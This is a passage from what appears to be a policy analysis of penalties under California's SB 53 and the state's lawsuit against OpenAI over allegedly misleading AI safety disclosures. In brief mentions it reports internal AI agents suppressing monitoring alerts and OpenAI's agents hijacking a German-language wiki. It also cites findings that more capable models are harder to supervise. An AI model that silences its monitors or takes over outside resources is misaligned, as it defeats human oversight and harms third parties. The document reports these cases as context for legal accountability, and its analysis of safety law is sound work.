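The total depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation, which could be each loss of control, each misleading statement or each person who received one. If a million people had read a misleading page about OpenAI's testing and the court counted every reader, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Judges can set a lower amount per violation and would probably stay far below that maximum, but they have sometimes counted a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing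 of pelvic mesh implants. That was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, a count based on the number of misleading communications.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations either. The Midas Project's allegations could amount to three violations, one for each release, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or twelve, one for each missing tier in each release, with a maximum of $12 million. A false sentence that appears in a system card, a blog post and a framework could be one violation or three. By contrast, a new California law on social media allows penalties of up to $1 million per child when a platform negligently harms children, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. With a defined unit like that, a company can estimate its exposure in advance, and the total grows with the harm.

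Court orders could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. If a judge required it to test dangerous models only in properly isolated environments with constant monitoring, the company might have to rebuild systems, hire staff and postpone experiments. It would also face punishment for contempt if it disobeyed. SB 53's penalty section allows only fines, which may be one reason the state turned to broader laws. Courts are poorly equipped to design testing environments, though, and an order that specified today's technology could soon be obsolete. A better order would set the result OpenAI must achieve and appoint an outside expert to check it.

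Lawsuits can also lead to much larger settlements. Mondaq reports that one of the largest social media companies agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, Washington, D.C., and US territories, and to change its platform to protect young users. That case involved far more people and much longer litigation, but it suggests that a company sued by many states could have to pay more than the $2,500 in California's statute. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

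### Whether penalties teach companies to say less

The main objection to these penalties is that companies can avoid them by publishing vague statements, such as "we take biological risks seriously", instead of claims a prosecutor can check, such as a precise refusal rate.

California's lawsuit gives companies some reason to think this way. NPR reports that the state drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had started to publish voluntarily. Bonta also cited OpenAI's report in October that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other labs may well advise against publishing similar findings.

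Supporters of penalties can reply that much of the disclosure is compulsory. A large developer in California must publish a framework covering ten topics, and with each new frontier model it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The maximum fine for publishing nothing is the same as for lying. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the developer has less reason to leave things out for fear of bad publicity.

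This reply addresses total silence but not vagueness. The committee that analysed SB 53 noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are". Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, those that promise little are less likely to be penalised. OpenAI would have faced no complaint about missing risk tiers if it had never promised to assign any. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

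There is little evidence yet of how companies have reacted. OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings after California opened its investigation and served its subpoena, which counts somewhat against the objection. However, the state accuses OpenAI of withholding the details of most incidents. But before the lawsuit, OpenAI had also kept quiet about the German-language wiki its agents hijacked.

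Legislators could specify more of what companies must publish, so that a developer could not escape the false-statement rule by replacing numbers with reassuring adjectives. For a refusal rate, they might require the model version, the number of requests, who wrote them and how many test runs the company made. California could also promise lower penalties to companies that promptly report an incident or correct their own mistakes, unless they caused the harm deliberately. The promise should not cover a company that comes forward only after a journalist or whistleblower has contacted it.

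Detection matters as much as the wording of the law. An attorney general who can't see a company's logs will mostly catch companies that contradict themselves in public. One new California law sets up a framework for independent audits and another sets up a registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws could help detect false safety claims, but not much unless auditors examine the records behind those claims.

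### Personal liability for executives

SB 53 fines companies, so shareholders bear the cost. An executive who approves a misleading system card to meet a launch date may receive a bonus for the launch and lose nothing when the company pays a $1 million fine two years later. This is the best argument for holding individuals liable as well.

California has not named any executive in its lawsuit, but it has sued 100 unnamed "Does", a standard device that lets a plaintiff add defendants as the case develops. In an earlier case, Florida sued Sam Altman along with several OpenAI entities. According to the Florida Attorney General, Altman and OpenAI ignored repeated warnings and put speed to market ahead of users' safety while falsely assuring them that the product was safe. These are also only allegations. The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, including self-harm and violence, not about catastrophic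 risk, but it could show whether a state can hold an AI executive responsible for a company's safety assurances.

Executives who have gone to prison for lying about what a technology can do have usually been convicted of lying to investors. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, was sentenced to more than 11 years for defrauding investors, but the jury acquitted her of the charges of defrauding patients. A similar case against an AI executive would probably also depend on what the executive had told investors, and would not involve the people whom a dangerous model might harm.

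There are good reasons to be cautious about executive liability. Dozens of people may contribute to a system card, and a chief executive can't personally rerun the tests it describes. If the law made executives liable for every error, they might publish as little as possible or appoint a junior safety officer to take the blame. Some of the people best qualified to run safety teams might refuse the job.

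Financial reporting rules offer a workable precedent. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of US listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and anyone who knowingly certifies a false one can face up to ten years in prison. An AI law could require the executive who approves a model's release to certify that the company ran the tests described in the system card, that the published results match the logs, and that the company followed its safety framework or disclosed where it had not. The executive should not have to certify that the model is safe, because nobody can honestly promise that.

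The standard for the executive's state of mind should be higher than SB 53's standard for companies. It is fair to fine a company for publishing a number that nobody checked, but a personal penalty should require evidence that the executive knew the number was false or ignored a clear warning, such as a tester's message that the logs showed 90 percent. A university would judge a researcher who did the same thing by roughly the same standard. A signed certificate would make this standard easier to meet, because the executive could not claim that checking the number was somebody else's job.
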